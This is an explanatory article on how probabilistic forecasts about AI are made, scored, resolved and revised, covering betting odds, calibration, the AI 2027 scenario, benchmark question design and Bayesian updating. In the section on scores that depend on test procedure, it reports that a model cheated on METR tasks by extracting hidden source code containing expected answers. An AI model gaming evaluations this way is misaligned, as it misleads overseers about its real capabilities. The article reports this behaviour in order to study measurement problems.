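# Probabilistic forecasts about AI: how they are made, revised, scored and judged

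## What a probabilistic forecast claims

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to a stated event, or spreads probabilities across the possible values of a quantity, before anyone knows the outcome. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades, and economists, epidemiologists and intelligence analysts make them too. Forecasts about artificial intelligence range from next year's test scores to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Researchers make these forecasts in surveys, members of the public make them on forecasting websites, and a few small organisations work mainly on forecasting AI.

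A probabilistic forecast states how strongly the forecaster expects an outcome, given the information she has. She may give a model a 40% chance of reaching a certain score by December while a colleague with other information says 70%, and neither has necessarily made a mistake. A report of the score a model earned last month, by contrast, is either right or wrong. A forecast also differs from fiction about the future, because the forecaster commits to a number that anyone can score by a fixed formula once the outcome is known.

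Many confident opinions about AI are too vague to test. The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that people will say AIs can never reason, but will not say that no AI will ever beat a human at Go, because a match could prove them wrong. A vague prediction has to be made precise before it can be given a probability. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research had to decide what would count as "powerful AI" before giving the prediction a probability of about 6%.

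### Probability as a price

Nobody can observe a degree of belief directly. In "Truth and Probability" (written in 1926), the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed measuring it by the bets a person would accept, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti independently arrived at a similar idea. If a ticket pays $1 when a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, its fair price for someone who gives the event a 40% chance is 40 cents (0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $0). She would buy the ticket at 35 cents, sell it at 45, and be indifferent between buying and selling at 40. Odds can also express a degree of belief. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader converted a 25% forecast of AGI by 2027 into odds of 3 to 1, so that the believer would stand to lose $1,000 or gain $3,000.

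A person's prices must also be consistent with each other. Suppose she values the ticket on an event at 60 cents and the ticket on its opposite at 55. A trader can sell her both for $1.15. Exactly one will pay out, so she gets back $1 and loses 15 cents whatever happens. If her prices add up to less than $1, say 40 and 50 cents, the trader can buy both tickets from her for 90 cents, and she has to pay out $1. She avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to exactly $1. De Finetti called prices that allow no sure loss coherent, and showed that they are the ones that obey the ordinary rules of probability. Philosophers call this the Dutch book argument.

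Coherence doesn't make a forecast accurate, though. Someone who gives a 95% chance that AGI will arrive within a week and a 5% chance that it won't is coherent. The argument constrains only how a person's probabilities relate to one another, so forecasters also need outcomes and scores to judge how well those probabilities match what happens.

No money has to change hands. Ramsey thought that people are in effect betting all the time, as when they walk to the station expecting the train to run. The imagined ticket mainly helps forecasters check what they really think. If a forecaster announces 90% but finds that she would not pay 60 cents for the ticket, she has learned that she does not believe her own forecast.

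Treating a probability as a betting price has a few problems. Ramsey saw that people may be reluctant or over-eager to bet, and that an extra dollar matters less to the rich. A person with $10,000 in savings may think a coin fair and still refuse to put all of it on heads for a prize of $20,000. She refuses because she fears ruin, so her refusal doesn't show what probability she gives heads. Small stakes largely remove that difficulty, but they make very small probabilities hard to measure. At one chance in a million, a ticket that pays $1 is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent, and no one can tell from such prices whether she means one in a million or one in ten million. Raising the prize to $1 million makes the ticket worth $1, but it brings back risk aversion and raises doubts about whether the other side would pay. For some AI forecasts, winnings may also be worth little if the event happens.

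Forecasters also differ in how firmly they hold a number. In the strict theory, a forecaster would buy or sell a bet at the same price. Real people often have two prices, and another reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested publishing both, because the further apart they are, the less information the forecaster claims to have. A forecaster who would buy at 30 cents and sell only at 50 is more candid if she publishes those two prices than if she publishes only 40%.

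### Events that happen only once

Some critics regard a probability as a frequency, such as the share of a thousand coin tosses that land heads. They argue that a 40% chance of AGI by a given year is meaningless, because AGI will arrive once or never and so the 40% can't be a frequency.

The betting reading answers part of this objection, because a ticket on a single event can have a price. Frequencies also depend on ignorance more than the critics allow. Readers of Astral Codex Ten gave the example of a jar with one ball left in it. The ball already has a definite colour, so anyone who gives a probability that it is red is describing their own ignorance of the colour. The same is true of a coin already in the air, if a good enough physicist could work out how it will land.

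The more practical reply is that one-off events can be checked in bulk. Over several years a forecaster might give 10% to each of a hundred unrelated events, such as an election upset, a merger, a new export ban or a record on some test. None of them recurs, but about ten of the hundred should happen. Forecasters call this match between stated probabilities and frequencies calibration. It is a check on the forecaster's habits and cannot show that any one of her probabilities was right. It is harder to judge how far a good record on elections and mergers supports a forecast of AGI, since that depends on whether the same habits work there.

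It follows that one unlikely event proves little. In 2016 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a little under one chance in three of winning the presidency, and a reader of Astral Codex Ten recalls the comedian Trevor Noah grilling him afterwards about how Trump could then have won. But things with one chance in three happen about a third of the time. Take a forecaster who gives 10% to each of twenty independent events. If she is right about all of them, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so a critic who waits for a single "failure" will nearly always find it. Seven of the twenty are another matter. With true chances of 10%, seven or more would happen only about once in 400 such sets, and it would be more reasonable to conclude that her 10% was too low. (If the events hang together, as AI milestones tend to, the twenty count for fewer and the verdict weakens.)

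A single event strictly refutes a forecast only if the forecast gave it a 0% chance. But a surprise can be a good reason to look for a fault in the forecast, especially if a rival view made the event much more probable. This happened to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, in November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing. From its figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the group's model forecasts had given a speed-up that large by then a probability of under 4%. The group could have attributed this to chance, since events with a 4% probability should happen about one time in twenty-five. Instead, it looked for faults in its model and moved its forecasts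 sharply earlier. That seems the right response, though the 1.7 is inferred from an estimate that METR itself hedged widely.

### The kinds of forecast

The simplest probabilistic forecast gives a single probability for a yes/no event. A forecast of a quantity needs a range or a full probability distribution. For example, half of the roughly thirty questions Carlini put to his readers ask for a low and a high figure that the reader is 90% sure the answer lies between. A reader who does this well will still see about one answer in ten fall outside the range.

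A forecast of a date is a spread over years, and people usually report it by one summary figure. Two are in common use and they can lie years apart, as in this invented spread for some AI milestone:

| Year | Chance it arrives in that year | Chance it has arrived by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 48% | – |

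The most likely year, or mode, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2029. The forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still think the milestone will probably come later, because her forecast has a long tail of late dates. Scott Alexander gives one reason for such a tail in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Part of the probability he puts on dates past 2045 reflects a residual chance that he is wrong about everything.

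A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. Lifland and colleagues expect an AI that outperforms the best human researchers at AI research to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, gives forecasts that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A worldwide pause in 2027 would leave such a forecast neither right nor wrong, like a bet that is called off and the stakes returned. Readers who ignore the condition can badly misread the forecast. Suppose someone gives an event a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her unconditional forecast for the event is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%.

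### Scenario and forecast: the case of *AI 2027*

A scenario is a detailed story of one way the future could go. Its author need not think it the most likely way or give it a probability. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that attracted wide attention, including from the US vice-president. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents that take over its research during 2027. The story then splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending, and in the race ending the AIs kill off humanity. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who make up much of the AI Futures Project, called the scenario both their best guess and "one of many possible futures".

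The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode, the single most likely year. When the scenario launched, Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved later, to 2028, and that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading it as a fast scenario at about the 80th percentile, with a roughly 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

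Much of the press missed this. In January 2026 the Guardian reported, in an article the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. It said he had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and gave 2034 for superintelligence, though it mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that journalists had compared an old mode with a new model's output at median settings, and had mistaken the settings of another author, Eli Lifland, for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. These shifts, of about two and a half and three and a half years, are real but smaller than the headlines implied. The group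 conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Having "2027" in the title also made the mistake easy to make.

Soon after *AI 2027* was published, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of claims about imminent AGI, called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He repeated the words in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* after Kokotajlo moved his dates. Marcus objected that the scenario used the techniques of a thriller, described no serious alternatives and put no probabilities on the steps of its story.

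A well-known result in psychology, which Marcus mentions, lies behind this. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former student activist, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Anyone who trades at prices that follow this pattern is guaranteed to lose money. If a bettor values the "bank teller" ticket at 20 cents and the "feminist bank teller" ticket at 30, a trader can buy the first from her and sell her the second. She immediately loses 10 cents, and whenever her own ticket pays a dollar, she owes a dollar on the one she sold.

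Adding detail to a story can't raise its probability, even though it makes the story easier to believe. Ten independent details, each 80% likely, are all true with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The probability falls less when the details support each other. If the first is 80% likely and each later one is 95% likely given all those before it, the probability that all ten are true is 0.8 × 0.95⁹, still only about 50%.

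Marcus multiplied the probabilities of eight conditions for *AI 2027*, taking each as 5% and all as independent, and got about 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹, which he described as indistinguishable from zero. The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are doubtful. The conditions are far from independent, because a company that has automated its AI research is surely much more likely to reach the next step than one that has not. If each step has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the product is about 0.4%, a hundred million times larger. Both figures estimate the probability of that particular scenario. The chance that superintelligence arrives by some route within the decade must be higher, and that is what most readers want to know. Lifland makes a similar distinction in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, where he says the main points were what the team thought most likely,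 while many of the details were individually unlikely.

"Fiction" is a fair description of the prose in *AI 2027*, but it fits its authors' conduct less well. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, and they wrote concretely so that others could later judge who had been right. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) went back and graded the story's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Marcus has a stronger case in asking for probabilities, which *AI 2027* gives mostly in an appendix on when AI would surpass the best human programmers. Marcus calls the appendix thoughtful and notes that only one of its three forecasts gave as much as a 50% chance of that happening by 2027.

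The distinction still matters for the newer forecasts. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a response to the November 2026 update, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

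## Writing a question that can be settled

Two people who give 40% and 70% to "a superhuman AI researcher in 2027" may disagree only about what the phrase means. One may mean a system that beats the best human researchers at every part of the job, and the other a system that runs experiments faster than a good engineer. Nobody can compare or score their forecasts until the two agree on what would count as such a researcher.

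To agree on how the outcome will be decided, forecasters turn the topic into a question with written rules. Resolution means deciding what the outcome was under those rules. If the rules don't settle the outcome, whoever runs the question annuls it and does not score the forecasts.

### From an opinion to a question

Take the opinion that AI will get much better at coding this year. A forecaster could tie it to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets developers compare AI models. Suppose there is a coding test called benchmark B (an invented example), and the best score on it on 1 January is 55%. Here are four attempts at a question:

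| Draft | Loopholes it leaves |
|---|---|
| "AI will get much better at coding this year." | Which kind of coding, and how much is "much"? Almost any year could pass or fail. |
| "AI will do much better on benchmark B this year." | A believer can claim success at 62%, and a sceptic can deny it at 85%. |
| "An AI model will reach 80% on benchmark B by 31 December." | Does a secret model count? Does 79.6% round up? Can the model try each task a hundred times? Does the company's own test count? Must the score be public by the deadline, or only the model? |
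| "A public model will score at least 80.0% on benchmark B by 31 December, with one attempt per task, according to the maintainers' leaderboard." | The maintainers may correct the tasks, change how they run the test, fall behind with testing or close the leaderboard. |

The last draft has an event, a threshold, a deadline and a source for the answer. It still needs a judge and a plan for when the source fails. A finished question might read:

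> Will a model that any member of the public can use by 31 December score at least 80.0% on benchmark B, with one attempt per task? The answer comes from the maintainers' leaderboard as it stands on 31 January. The score must be for the version of the test in use when the question opened, and the run must use the maintainers' standard software and follow their rule on cheating. If the maintainers no longer publish such scores, a named judge will use results from independent testers who followed the same rules. If there are no such results, the judge will annul the question.

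The extra month gives the maintainers time to test a model that comes out in late December. The threshold is the writer's choice, and someone who thinks 70% would already be "much better" will want a different question. The answer can still be No even though AI has become much better at coding, if a company builds a model that would score 90% but keeps it for its own staff.

Real questions often fall short of this. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and the forecasting website Metaculus carried the same questions. One was about the best score on "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the answer, 1.13, was the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on just five of the seven tasks. Epoch thinks two rival models might well have done better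 if anyone had tested them. So the answer depended partly on which models had been tested and on which tasks.

A question's background figures need the same care as its rules. AI Digest's forecasters saw a starting score of about 24% for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. That score came from OpenAI's own test of its model o3, while the final answer, 40.7%, came from Epoch's tests, which often give lower scores. Epoch's best figure for o3 was 18.7%, so anyone who compares 24% with 40.7% will underestimate how much the models improved.

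### Benchmarks that change after the question opens

In May 2026, Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the main set, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in the hardest tier. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

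Errors on this scale can decide a question by themselves. If a third of the problems have wrong reference answers, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only about 67%. Reaching 80% on the old version would have been close to impossible, however good the models became. A forecaster who gave it a 5% chance because she doubted that AI could do the mathematics would have scored well even if she was wrong about that.

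A writer can tie the question to the benchmark version in use when the question opens, as in the example above. This protects people who have already forecast, but it keeps the benchmark's errors, and testers may stop running new models on the old version. The writer can instead let the question follow the maintainers' corrections, which gets closer to what people want to know but changes the question after some of them have forecast. Stating the choice at the start matters more than which option the writer picks.

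OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 everyday computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, keeps changing. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in a major update in July 2025 and have since updated a tenth of the task instructions. A tenth of the tasks also rely on live data from the web. The published answer to AI Digest's question about the best score at the end of 2025 changed too, from 66.3% to 72.6%, when Epoch revised its analysis. The median forecast had been 60%, so the revision doubled the forecasters' apparent error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

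When a question has bands, such a revision can change which band wins. Manifold's betting market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* covered the same number, used AI Digest as its source, and counted a score exactly on a boundary in the higher band. It paid out on 70–80%, but the unrevised figure would have fallen in the band below. A question therefore also needs a date after which the answer stands, even if someone later finds a better figure.

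### Scores that depend on how the test is run

Sometimes nobody has made a mistake and the number is still in doubt. METR publishes time horizons for AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate depends heavily on what one does with such attempts:

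| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a question had been whether any model would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of June 2026. On this evidence, the answer is No under METR's standard rule and Yes under the other two. Naming the standard rule in advance would establish which figure to use, but a judge would still have to decide whether that figure counts, because METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

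The software around a model, called a harness, can matter as much as the scoring. It passes tasks to the model, returns the model's moves and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores under two harnesses on a benchmark of small games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A question with an 80% threshold would therefore resolve as No under the Standard harness and Yes under the Provider Adapter harness.

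ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. It now reports both scores with labels, but someone writing a question about "the top score on ARC-AGI-3" in the spring of 2026 had little reason to specify a harness. The first clear warning came in July, with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned the same two features in GPT-5.6 Sol.

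Such cases also make it risky to settle a question "according to credible media reports". Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without a caveat.

### A category that vanished

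AI Digest's survey also included questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for rating dangerous abilities in its models. The 2023 version rated four areas, including persuasion, as low, medium, high or critical. Forecasters estimated the probability that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a model with a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher" on persuasion, meaning its rating before any safeguards. The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, and the organisers voided the question.

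The organisers could have read the question literally and answered No, since OpenAI cannot report a high score in a category it has abolished. That would have rewarded the people who gave low probabilities, though hardly any of them can have been predicting that OpenAI would drop the category. Voiding the question seems fairer, but the organisers had to make that choice when they could already see who would gain. They could have avoided this with one sentence in the original rules about what would happen if the category was removed.

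### How often resolution goes wrong

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automated system gets the answers to its own forecasting questions wrong. The system's AI agents read news articles and company reports, drafted 14,073 questions and discarded those that other agents judged ambiguous, trivial or hard to check. That left 1,499 questions about events between mid-October and the end of December 2025. In January 2026, three agents searched the web for each answer, and a different model settled the 131 questions on which they disagreed.

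The researchers then paid an expert forecaster to settle 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. The expert found that the system had made four errors. It gave two wrong answers, one in each direction, and failed to annul two questions. From this the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions needed annulling for lack of data. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the named source did not publish the required figure for the other two.

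Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their automated questions need annulling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. They call this strong validation of their approach, which overstates the evidence. Their interval, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus figure. Their questions stayed open for less than three months, while some on Metaculus run for decades, which gives a source far more time to disappear. The comparison also covers only annulments, not how often Metaculus wrongly resolves a question as Yes or No. When outside forecasters rated 149 of the automated questions, they rejected 12, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

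The researchers sorted their questions into twelve topics, none of which was AI. AI benchmarks change often, so AI questions may not do as well as those in the study.

 

Even a small error rate in judging limits what anyone can learn from very confident forecasts. If a judge gets two answers in a hundred wrong, as in this sample, those mistakes will obscure the difference between a forecaster who says 99% and one who says 99.9%.

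The hardest answers to check were those where nothing had happened. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would know, so a lack of reports is good evidence for No. It is much weaker evidence when the event is an obscure addition to a government sanctions list, but in such cases the agents treated a lack of search results as proof that the event hadn't happened. Many events in AI could also go unreported. For example, a company that trains an unusually large model does not have to tell anyone.

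### Defining AGI for a question

AGI is the event many people most want forecast, and it is among the hardest to define. As IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out, even people who define it as AI that matches humans at most tasks can disagree about which tasks count and which humans to compare it with.

One solution is a list of tests. In an older wording of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system has to do four things:

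- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation, of the kind that would win the silver medal of a contest called the Loebner Prize;
- score 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

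Metaculus also has a more demanding version, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try hard to expose it as a machine. It must also be able to assemble a model Ferrari from instructions, given suitable robotic parts, and do very well on a broad knowledge test and a set of programming problems.

A list gives every forecaster the same target, and outsiders can check how much of it AI has already met. But the date depends on whichever item AI meets last. An AI that could do all office work but not build the Ferrari would fail, while a much less useful system might pass. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests in *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* that someone could train an existing model on the older list's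 exam, pronoun test and game. Metaculus requires a "unified" system, one that can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam question, so that nobody can combine four separate programs, but the critic's specially trained model would also meet that requirement.

A list of requirements can also become outdated. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) ended in March 2025 with the answer "Ambiguous". The AGI question requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so it doesn't depend on the contest continuing, but someone then has to judge what would have won. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. A "confident credible statement" from the developers can also settle the matter, which gives a good deal of weight to companies that profit from the claim.

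The other approach is to rely on a person's judgement from the start. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would say by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

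Bostrom can weigh evidence that no one foresaw in 2022, and a company can't train a model to satisfy him as it could train one to pass a fixed exam. The question is also short and easy to write. However, forecasters must also predict what Bostrom will do. He could set an unusually high bar, change his mind about what AGI means, fall ill or decline to comment. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and thinks that, if it does, Bostrom is 60% likely to say so in time. Her answer should be about 6%, and a reader who takes that as her forecast for AGI will think her more sceptical than she is.

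A panel reduces dependence on one person, but it can also cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a survey in which experts forecast what share of panellists would later choose each of several scenarios as the closest match to events. The institute revised its report after a critic objected to how it had presented the answers. Expecting 30% of a panel to choose "slow progress" is different from giving slow progress a 30% chance, because someone could be certain that progress will be middling and still expect the panel to split.

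The definition used in a question can affect the forecast more than the choice of forecaster does. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a summary of the 2022 tournament, reports that superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" meeting a list of tests would exist by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that fully replaces human labour, or a comparable transformation. A journalist could truthfully report either that superforecasters expect something like AGI by 2060 or that they think it unlikely by 2070.

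### What is easy to settle and what people want to know

Writing a precise question takes a lot of work, and the result may be a question few people care about. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" in use. Sempere describes two options for such terms and finds neither great. Question writers can leave the terms loose and accept that people will forecast slightly different things, or they can put a lot of effort into defining them exactly.

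Terms that sound technical can be just as ambiguous. Forecasters often ask how many arithmetic operations a dollar will buy. But chips perform more operations when the numbers are less precise, and people disagree on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. The dollar amount is also unclear when a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's own chips. Sempere's group defined a "leading lab" as any lab that in the past two years had trained a model with at least a hundredth of the computing used for the largest one at the time. That definition can include new labs, but it works only as long as someone keeps good records of the largest training runs.

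Writers who don't specify how a question will be settled tend to have trouble judging later whether their prediction came true. *Hurtling through 2026* describes its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs, he decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then found that this was more ambiguous than he had assumed.

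The question about Benchmark B, by contrast, is easy to settle, but an employer deciding whether to hire junior programmers learns little from the answer. Epoch makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A high score on RE-Bench doesn't show that AI can take over that research. The employer would learn more from a question about how many programmers firms like hers will employ in two years. That question takes longer to settle, though, and the answer will also depend on interest rates and many other things besides AI.

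A partial remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed. An index for coding might combine benchmark B with the share of a company's software that AI writes and the number of programming job openings. If all three move together, it matters less that each is flawed. Sempere warns that these sets of questions cost more to run and can be dull to forecast, and that some ideas, such as "disempowering humanity", stay ambiguous anyway.

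The answers to the gravest questions may come too late to be useful. If AI permanently disempowers humanity, there may be nobody left to settle the question or collect on a correct forecast. Writers can instead ask what another group, when surveyed a year from now, will say the probability is. That question has a clear answer, but like the one about Bostrom, it is about what other people will think.

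## Setting a probability and revising it as information arrives

Once the question about benchmark B has proper rules, the forecaster needs a first probability that the best score will rise from 55% to 80% within the year. Before looking at any particular model, she can ask how often a rise like this happened in comparable cases, which is called the base rate.

Suppose she finds 20 older benchmarks where the best score was around 55% at the start of a year. On 8 of them, a model passed 80% by the end of that year. The base rate is 8/20, so she starts at 40%.

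With only 20 cases, the 95% interval for the underlying frequency runs from about 22% to 61%, if she treats them as a random sample. The result also depends on which benchmarks she regards as comparable. If 9 of the 20 tested coding, and models passed 80% on 6 of those, the base rate for coding benchmarks is 67%, but that rate comes from an even smaller sample. No rule determines which group is right, but she should choose one before she counts. Otherwise it is easy to keep redefining "comparable" until the answer matches what she already believed.

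Some events, such as the arrival of AGI, have never happened, so a plain count of past cases would give them a probability of zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If every year since 1956, when researchers founded AI as a field, counts as a failed trial, there have been 70 failures, and the probability of AGI arriving next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. Someone who starts counting in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, has 14 failures and gets 1/16, or about 6%. The rule suits a person who knows nothing else about the subject, but the result still depends on the starting date she chooses.

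### Extending a trend

The base rate leaves out how fast scores on benchmark B are rising. If the best score has been gaining two points a month, another year at that pace would take it from 55% to 79%, just short of the threshold. Forecasters call this trend extrapolation. Scores can't rise at a constant rate for long on a test that stops at 100%, so people who forecast AI often prefer a quantity without a ceiling, such as METR's time horizon.

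In METR's table of January 2026, the model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. If time horizons double every d days, the figure t days later is 320 × 2^(t/d) minutes. The forecaster has only to choose d:

| Trend | Doubling time | Time horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate for models since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |
| METR's estimate for models since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
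| METR's original long-run estimate | about 7 months | 18 hours |

The highest answer is five times the lowest, although all three start from the same model and the arithmetic is correct. A short window reflects a recent change of pace but leaves few data points to fit a trend to. *METR Time Horizons* notes that when METR first suggested horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, it had only six data points for that period. The same post predicts that the fast pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks, takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. So a forecaster may accept that horizons have been doubling every 89 days without expecting that pace to last another year.

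The trend also may not be exponential. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, people strongly disagree about to what extent horizons will rise faster than exponentially as developers add computing power and improve their methods, and different assumptions about this can lead to vastly different predictions.

If a forecaster can't choose between the three trends, it is better to give each one a weight and its own error than to report their average of 49 hours, which would hide the disagreement. Suppose she weights them equally and thinks each has about a one-in-three chance of being off by more than a factor of two, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the horizon will be at least 40 hours is then 88% under the fast trend, 45% under the middle one and 12% under the slow one, for an average of 48%. The combined forecast has a median of 38 hours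 and an 80% range from about 11 to 140 hours. If she instead puts 60% of the weight on the fast trend and 20% on each of the others, the chance of reaching 40 hours rises to 64%. The weights are her judgement, and publishing them lets others see where they disagree with her.

### Combining several people's estimates

People's forecasts differ as much as trends do, and there are several ways to combine them into one. Suppose five people give benchmark B chances of 10%, 30%, 40%, 45% and 99%. The median is 40% and the arithmetic mean is about 45%.

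A third method averages the logarithms of the odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% is odds of 1/9, with a natural logarithm of −2.2, and 99% is odds of 99, with a logarithm of 4.6. The average of the five logarithms is 0.19, which converts back to odds of 1.21, or a probability of 55%.

If the fifth person now says 99.9%, the median doesn't move and the mean hardly does, but the log-odds average jumps to 66%. Averaging log-odds gives extreme forecasts a lot of weight, which is sensible if the fifth person has seen the results of a secret test but dangerous if she is merely reckless. The median protects against recklessness, but her extreme confidence then has no effect even when it is justified. Surveys of AI forecasts usually report medians, which seems right when the organisers know little about the respondents.

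If a group's forecast is the average of its members' log odds, news that triples everyone's odds also triples the group's odds. The result is therefore the same whether people revise their forecasts before or after someone combines them. The ordinary mean lacks this property.

### How far new evidence should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, tells the forecaster what to do with it:

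new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Time passing without success is also evidence. Suppose that no model has reached 80% on benchmark B by the end of June. In January, the forecaster gave a 60% chance that the whole year would pass without success. She assumes a constant hazard, meaning that success is equally likely on any day if it hasn't come yet. Each half of the year therefore has a √0.6, or about 77%, chance of passing without success. With only the second half left, the chance of success is about 23%.

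Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If a model is going to succeed during the year, there is a 44% chance that it will do so in the second half. If no model is going to succeed, a first half without success is certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.44, which lowers her odds from 0.67 to 0.29, a probability of 22.5%.

The constant hazard is only an assumption. Scores tend to climb, so success may be more likely late in the year. If she had given success a 10% chance of coming in the first half and a 30% chance of coming in the second, and it hadn't come by the end of June, she would revise her forecast to 30/90, or 33%. She would also want to check the current best score, since success would be much more likely with a score of 78% in June than with 56%.

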